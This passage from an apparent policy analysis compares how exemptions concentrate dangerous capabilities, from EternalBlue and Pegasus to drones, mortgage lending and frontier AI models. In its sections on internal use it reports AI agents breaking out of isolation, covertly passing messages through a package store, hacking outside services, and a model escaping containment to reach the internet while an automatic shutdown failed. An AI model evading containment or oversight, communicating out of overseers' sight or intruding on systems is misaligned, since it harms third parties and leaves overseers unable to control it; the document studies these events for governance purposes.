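An unknown flaw in popular software is useful to spies and dangerous to everyone who runs the software. The main American law against hacking makes it a crime to use such a flaw to break into a stranger's computer, but it exempts lawfully authorised intelligence and police work. This exemption resembles California's exclusion of risks from lawful federal activity.

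The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out how the government decides whether to keep a security flaw secret or report it to the company that can fix it. The policy prioritizes disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Agencies that may want to use the flaw take part in the decision, so this isn't outside review.

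Outsiders also can't judge how often the process favours disclosure. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Ten of these came from reconsidering cases from earlier years, and the appendix gives no figure for flaws the government kept secret. The journalist Kim Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, adds that agencies can leave some flaws out of the review. Even if the government discloses most of the flaws it finds, as officials have said, those it keeps secret could be the most dangerous.

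EternalBlue was a tool for exploiting one such flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to eWeek, a group backed by the NSA allegedly built it. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch.

Many organisations hadn't installed the patch when the WannaCry worm began spreading on 12 May. It infected between 200,000 and 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017). Johnson also quotes an estimate of more than $1 billion in damage over the first four days, from a company that sells protection against such attacks. The American government blamed North Korea for the attack.

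Six weeks later, Russia's military launched NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread around the world. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and put the damage in the billions of dollars (Government Executive, *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack*, 2018). The common estimate is $10 billion (Information Security Buzz, *NotPetya*, 2019). EternalBlue did not cause all of this damage, because NotPetya also spread using passwords stolen from infected computers.

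Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called WannaCry another example of why governments shouldn't stockpile software flaws, according to Fortune (2017). Microsoft had reason to shift attention from its faulty software, but an earlier warning from the NSA would have given customers years instead of two months to install a fix. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law journal article, uses both attacks to illustrate the conflict between the government's interest in using flaws and the public's interest in having them fixed.

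The NSA built its collection of exploits to spy on foreign computers. Laws against civilian hacking may have kept out lawful competitors, but they didn't give the agency that mission. EternalBlue, one of those exploits, reached civilians through theft, and two governments then did most of the known damage with it.

### Spyware for governments

Private companies also sell hacking tools only to governments. The Israeli company NSO Group sells its Pegasus spyware only to government agencies, and Israel's defence ministry must license its export. Pegasus can take over a phone and read its messages, and some versions can do this without the phone's owner clicking on anything.

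Of these technologies, spyware is the most similar to an AI capability that a developer withholds from the public and sells to exempt customers. A private detective who put Pegasus on someone's phone would be committing a crime in most countries, so government agencies are almost the only customers who can use it legally. The law therefore helps determine who owns spyware, but it does so by banning civilian use, which is far stricter than requiring an AI developer to assess risks and report incidents. Governments would also have wanted spyware whether or not civilians could buy it.

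NSO sold its Pegasus spyware only to governments, but some of them used it against journalists, activists and opposition politicians. WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 devices, and in 2025 an American jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. A judge later cut most of that award. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab have found many infections by examining victims' phones. These examinations give outsiders some evidence of what the spyware does, but only after someone has used it and only if it leaves traces.

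Hacking tools built for governments have also spread to other attackers. Google reported in August 2024 that hackers linked to the Russian government had used attack code identical or strikingly similar to code from NSO and another spyware company, Intellexa. Google didn't know how the hackers had acquired the code. In October 2025, Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. His employer had built them for the American government and selected allies.

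### Small drones

Small drones developed in the opposite direction. Armed forces have long had the most capable large drones, but hobbyists and film-makers created the market for small, cheap ones. The Chinese company DJI made camera drones that almost anyone could fly, and racing enthusiasts developed fast models that pilots fly while wearing video goggles.

American aviation rules from 2016 generally required civilian operators to keep small drones in sight and below 400 feet, while the armed forces followed their own rules. A 2018 law also banned civilians from arming drones without permission. Armies adopted consumer models because the drones were cheap, already on sale and good enough for finding an enemy trench, not because of either rule.

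Armed groups adopted small commercial drones early. Islamic State fighters used them to drop grenades during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies used large numbers of DJI drones to find targets. Ukrainian companies then began building attack drones from widely available parts, and they now make more than a million a year.

The drone maker DJI stopped selling in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, saying that it didn't want anyone to use its drones in combat. Both armies kept getting them through resellers. A company that sells to a mass market has little control over who ends up using its products, especially when those users are at war.

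The most capable small drones were in the lightly regulated consumer market before armies took much interest in them. Armies later overtook that market in weapons and resistance to jamming, mainly because of war. Soldiers could still learn something about the aircraft from civilian accident rates and battery tests, but not how reliably it would hit a tank.

### How much one-sided rules moved mortgage lending

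Researchers have tried to measure displacement in American mortgage lending. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks faced tighter rules and closer supervision. Many of those rules didn't apply to non-bank lenders, often called shadow banks, which make loans but take no deposits. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate how much of this growth came from regulation and how much from technology, such as online applications.

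The researchers began by comparing American counties, since new rules hit some banks harder than others. Counties whose main banks were short of capital, for example, were more exposed to stricter capital requirements. The researchers made similar comparisons for three other burdens: stricter treatment of mortgage servicing rights, which entitle their owner to collect borrowers' payments for a fee; lawsuits over earlier mortgages; and a change of supervisor after the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision. In each comparison, banks lent less where they faced more of the burden, and non-banks filled part of the gap.

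These comparisons are good evidence that regulation moved lending, but they can't show how much of the national growth it caused, because even the least exposed counties faced some new rules. The researchers therefore built a model in which borrowers choose between banks, ordinary non-banks and online lenders based on price and convenience. They fitted it to market data and used it to estimate how much non-banks would have grown if regulation or technology hadn't changed.

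The researchers attributed roughly 60 percent of the growth in the non-bank share to regulation and 30 percent to technology, leaving about 10 percent for other causes. The split depends on their model, because nobody can measure regulatory burden directly and they had to infer it from how lenders behaved.

The timing of some transactions also suggests that regulation was a factor. In the second quarter of 2013, as new international capital rules approached, banks transferred the servicing rights on more than 3 million loans to non-banks, seven times as many as in the previous quarter.

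Mortgage lending was easy to move from banks to other lenders because a borrower can get nearly the same loan from either, and both can sell the loan to the same government-backed buyers. The new rules also made some ordinary lending more expensive for banks. AI developers would have a similar reason to move if testing rules added a large cost to every sale, but the current rules cost the largest developers little compared with their revenue.

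AI customers also can't move between sectors as easily as mortgage borrowers can. A family that can't get a loan from a bank can go to a non-bank lender, but a company that can't buy a hacking agent can't get the access an intelligence agency has. The mortgage result is therefore better evidence that activity moves to less regulated civilian suppliers than that it moves to the military.

### The cases compared

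| Case | Whom civilian rules bound | Who was exempt | Where peak capability was | Did the rules move it there? | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | American exporters | Government agencies, for their own use | GCHQ and the NSA, with some knowledge at IBM | No, but export rules slowed civilian products | Independent rediscovery and publication |
| Nuclear technology | Civilian reactor operators | The Energy Department and its contractors | Government weapons programmes | No | Spying, peaceful assistance and reactor technology |
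| Software flaws | Private hackers | Authorised intelligence and police agencies | Probably intelligence agencies | Mostly no | Theft, then attacks by other states |
| Spyware | Private users | Government customers | Specialist companies and intelligence agencies | Partly, because civilian use is a crime | Misuse by customers, theft and resale |
| Small drones | Civilian pilots | Armed forces | The consumer market at first, then armies | No | Ordinary sales and resellers |
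| Mortgage lending | Banks | Non-bank lenders, from many bank rules | Not applicable; the study measured market share | Regulation caused about 60 percent of non-bank growth | Borrowers changed lenders |

Of these technologies, only civilian nuclear power had mandatory outside checks like those in the AI forecast. Nuclear weapons plants were exempt for decades, even when the department's own advisers wanted to end most of the exemption. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence that exempt uses remain untested by outsiders than that rules attract capability.

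### How far AI resembles these cases

Five technologies are a small sample, and most are famous because something went wrong or a secret came out. An agency that kept a powerful tool safe for 40 years wouldn't be in the table. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how often exempt tools escape, and it may omit long leads that nobody has disclosed.

A few cases can still show what is possible. EternalBlue shows that a tool built for an intelligence agency can harm people other than that agency's targets. But the cases can't show how often such tools escape or how likely the next escape is. The mortgage study can't show how common displacement is, because economists tend to look for it in markets where they already suspect it.

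AI also has a different origin from the atomic bomb or the secret work at GCHQ. Private companies build frontier models for a mass market and spend far more on them than armed forces do. But small drones also came from a mass market, and armies adopted them within a few years. Private companies don't always publish what they find, either. IBM agreed to keep its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret while it was developing a product for banks. These examples make it plausible that agencies will adopt commercial AI quickly and keep some findings secret, but they don't suggest that agencies will build better general-purpose models than the companies.

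Software is much easier to copy than a plutonium plant. If someone stole a military hacking model, criminals and foreign governments could have it within hours, so a dangerous capability might not stay with exempt users for long. Even without theft, civilian researchers might catch up sooner than they did in cryptography, where they took more than three years to match secret work on RSA and about 16 years to match it on differential cryptanalysis. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, but nobody knows whether a secret military model would lose its lead as quickly.

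A thief would need more than a copy of the model file to use it. EternalBlue ran on ordinary computers, but a frontier model needs expensive servers, and an agency's model may also depend on classified data or tools that the thief doesn't have. Those obstacles would slow criminals more than a rival government. However, a stolen model would be harder to neutralise than EternalBlue. Microsoft's patch protected any computer that installed it, while no single update could fix every flaw that a hacking model might find.

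## Other places where dangerous capabilities could gather

Powerful models that few outsiders have tested are also in use beyond armed forces and intelligence agencies. Developers run their newest models internally before release. They sometimes release a model only to chosen partners, and some publish models that anyone can download. At least for hacking, the strongest publicly known models were inside the companies first, where civilian law requires much less than it does at release.

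### Inside the developers

A model's developer always has it first. Anthropic spent several weeks using Claude Mythos Preview to search for software flaws before announcing the model in April 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, before GPT-6 Astra's release, announced that the model was the company's first to reach "critical" hacking ability.

An internal version can also be more dangerous than the released product. It may not have finished its safety training, and researchers may use it on a larger scale than any customer would. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Developers also switch off safeguards because they can't measure a model's full hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

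OpenAI was running a test of this kind in July when its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had told the agents to attack that company. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they exchanged messages by leaving files on an internal service for storing software packages. They also reached the internet through that service. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

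### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these summaries under California's public records law. Developers have to publish a report on a new model only when they make it available to somebody else, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need one.

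The duty to report incidents may not have covered the July break-in. As far as is known, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Another category of reportable incident covers models that undermine their developer's controls, but only if the model uses deception and the incident shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether agents that left each other messages on a storage service met those conditions.

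The EU's AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks that arise during a model's development and after its release. Companies that signed the code of practice also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But the duties apply to providers that place models on the market. Under Recital 97, the duties shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

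A model intended for customers is therefore covered during development, but a research model that stays in the laboratory may not be. The AI Office could argue that a research model is essential to the company's products if it helps build them, and that breaking into another company affects people's rights, but no court has decided the question.

These rules give developers an incentive to keep a strong model in-house for longer. Regulation would then shift dangerous capabilities into companies' internal use rather than into the military. The incentive is probably weak, since delaying a release also delays the income from it.

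### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's voluntary rules go further than the law. The company says its Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "high" capability. A model with "critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. GPT-6 Astra was the first model whose hacking ability triggered the stricter requirement. OpenAI then monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required it to pass tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before more employees could use it.

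OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its legal obligations. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what California and the EU require, and notes that the Preparedness Framework can go beyond the law and doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. The drawback is that OpenAI needs no outside approval to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, as it did when it stopped tracking persuasion, or to decide which safeguards to use. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, can reject its recommendations.

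### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training to answer questions by searching found a gap in the barriers meant to keep it offline. It used the system that looks up website addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

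OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and stopped running them with tools. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned to start a new run instead. During the pause it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

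OpenAI explained its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation: limits on what the model may access, a separate virtual machine, and a barrier between the whole computing cluster and the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack these barriers to find weaknesses.

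A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If the control system fails, the research models stop too.

OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to everyday use by staff, and another before its release to customers. The company considers the move to staff use a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation offers little protection at that point, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring.

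In October, outside reviewers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The new rules respond to actual failures, and the failed shutdown shows why OpenAI needed a central stop system, but they are still the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training run of this kind continues, but says these documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

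### Project Glasswing

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April to selected organisations only. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. It expected partners to search their own systems for flaws and test whether an intruder could get in.

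The company restricted Mythos Preview because, in the company's own tests, the model had discovered thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. An unofficial summary of the model's system card, also called *Project Glasswing*, adds that standard hacking puzzles were too easy to measure the model's ability.

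Partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside evaluator, also tested it in April, around the time of its first limited release.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to around 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a successful attack on the software of any of these new members could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a report that the new members included Samsung and NATO.

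The American export-control order then interrupted the use of Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval. On 6 October, the company replaced the hand-picked list with three access levels that security teams can apply for. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar programme for biologists. The price has also fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads).

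The most important change is that Anthropic's vetted customers now get the same underlying model as the public, with fewer restrictions. At first, the public couldn't use Mythos Preview at all. Mythos 5.2, however, is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

### Inside or outside the evaluation regime?

Legal evaluation requirements mostly cover releases to partners. SB 53 treats a model as deployed once its developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview to repair their own software, so the exception doesn't seem to apply, and Anthropic would have had to publish the same risk summary as for a public release. Under the EU act, supplying a model for commercial use in Europe counts as placing it on the market, even if the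 provider supplies it to only a few customers there for free.

Restricted customers are also easier to watch than the public. Anthropic knows who they are and by default keeps their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to check for misuse. It plans to let some customers run automated checks on their own computers instead. But Anthropic cannot see the users of Claude Gov on the Pentagon's classified networks at all.

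The selection of partners is less well supervised. No law governed whom Anthropic admitted, and a hospital or small software company that didn't qualify in April had to wait while larger organisations repaired their systems. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects. Partners can also keep what they learn from the model. An agency could use a flaw it found with Mythos to break into a foreign network, and testing the model wouldn't reveal that.

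Project Glasswing resembles the forecast in one respect, because a developer withheld a dangerous ability from the public and gave it to selected users, reportedly including a military alliance. But most of the named partners were private companies and software foundations, and Anthropic restricted the model because of its own assessment of the danger. A bank, which is subject to civilian law, can now apply for a less restricted hacking model.

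### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If that's right, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview at hacking between August and November 2026. AISI also warns of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

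The risk is irreversible because a downloaded model runs on the user's own computers. The developer can't see the prompts, close the account or update the model, and the user can train it not to refuse requests. A licence can forbid attacks, but the developer has to identify an attacker before it can sue. Even then, the Kimi K3 licence wouldn't help much. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the licence's conditions for large businesses cover separate agreements and branding and don't apply to internal use.

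Size is still an obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. But a criminal group could rent servers with enough memory, and a government could buy them.

Developers still have legal duties before and during publication. The EU act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. Kimi K3 probably passed the act's computing threshold, given its size. If so, its Chinese developer, Moonshot, must evaluate it to offer it in Europe. California's SB 53 also covers developers that let others copy their models, but its thresholds are higher, and Moonshot may fall below them. Regulators can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from sale, but they can't delete the copies people already have.

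In October, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malware, and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). If the final rule treats publishing a model's weights as an export, it could stop a developer from releasing a strong hacking model at all.

Outsiders can test an open model before its weights are published if its maker allows time for it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST describes a joint British and American assessment made in that interval, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model made progress on Irregular's hardest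 set of challenges but fully solved none.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, by contrast, removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it didn't want an open release to extend what freely available models can do. It released the model in October and published the weights in early November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

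| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released version kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Most of a model's hacking ability seems to come from general programming skill, so a developer can't remove much of that ability without making the model worse at ordinary work. Users could also train the released model on hacking material themselves. Anyone who wanted a stronger open model for these tasks could already use DeepSeek's.

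Kimi K3.1 Pro closely matches the simplest form of migration, in which a developer withholds an ability from the public but keeps a version that has it. Moonshot trained the stronger version, and a Chinese agency would have an obvious use for it. But no agency is publicly known to have received that version, and Moonshot said it withheld the ability as a precaution against misuse. China proposed export controls about a week before the release, probably too late to have determined how Moonshot trained the model.

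### Ranking the four settings

The table ranks the three alternatives and exempt security use. First place means the most capability in the first column, the most dangerous use in the second, and the least outside testing in the last. Capability means hacking ability, the only one of the three abilities that testers have measured in comparable ways across most of these settings. Dangerous use means use that harms people or breaks into systems without permission.

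| Setting | Peak hacking capability | Amount of dangerous use | Lack of outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal use | **1st.** Developers have every new model before anyone else, often with safeguards off | **3rd (guess).** OpenAI's agents broke into several services, and the company notified more than 100 organisations | **2nd (partly a guess).** Reviewers have examined some internal systems, but mostly by invitation |
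| Restricted release | **2nd.** Vetted customers get Mythos 5.2 with fewer restrictions than the public | **4th (guess).** There is no well-known case of a partner misusing it | **4th.** AISI tested Mythos Preview, and partners use known versions |
| Open-weight models | **4th.** AISI puts them four to seven months behind | **2nd (guess).** British officials link cheap open models to a rise in attacks | **3rd.** AISI and others tested Kimi K3, but nobody can test every altered copy |
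| Exempt security use | **3rd (guess).** Agencies use commercial models, and any secret improvements are unknown | **1st (partly a guess).** American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran with help from AI | **1st.** No outside evaluator is known to have tested a complete military targeting or hacking system |

The least certain ranking is exempt users' third place in hacking capability. They would rank first if an agency had secretly combined a commercial model with its own collection of software flaws.

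Exempt users rank first in the second column because of targeting. That ranking puts air strikes and stolen passwords on the same scale, though they aren't comparable, and AI didn't choose every target. For hacking alone, open-weight models would probably rank first, though the British evidence also mentions illegally resold access to closed models. The table omits ordinary commercial models, although a group linked to the Chinese government used one in the best-documented case of state hacking with AI.

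The last column supports the forecast's assumption only narrowly. Tests of a commercial model's abilities still apply when an army uses it, and internal use may involve a research model that no outsider has examined. Exempt use still ranks ahead because no outsider checks the complete system and secrecy can last for decades, whereas OpenAI published its September failure within a week.

The rankings would differ for other capabilities. For targeting, exempt users would rank first in every column. For persuasion, open-weight models would probably rank closer to the top in capability, because extra training can make even a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one.
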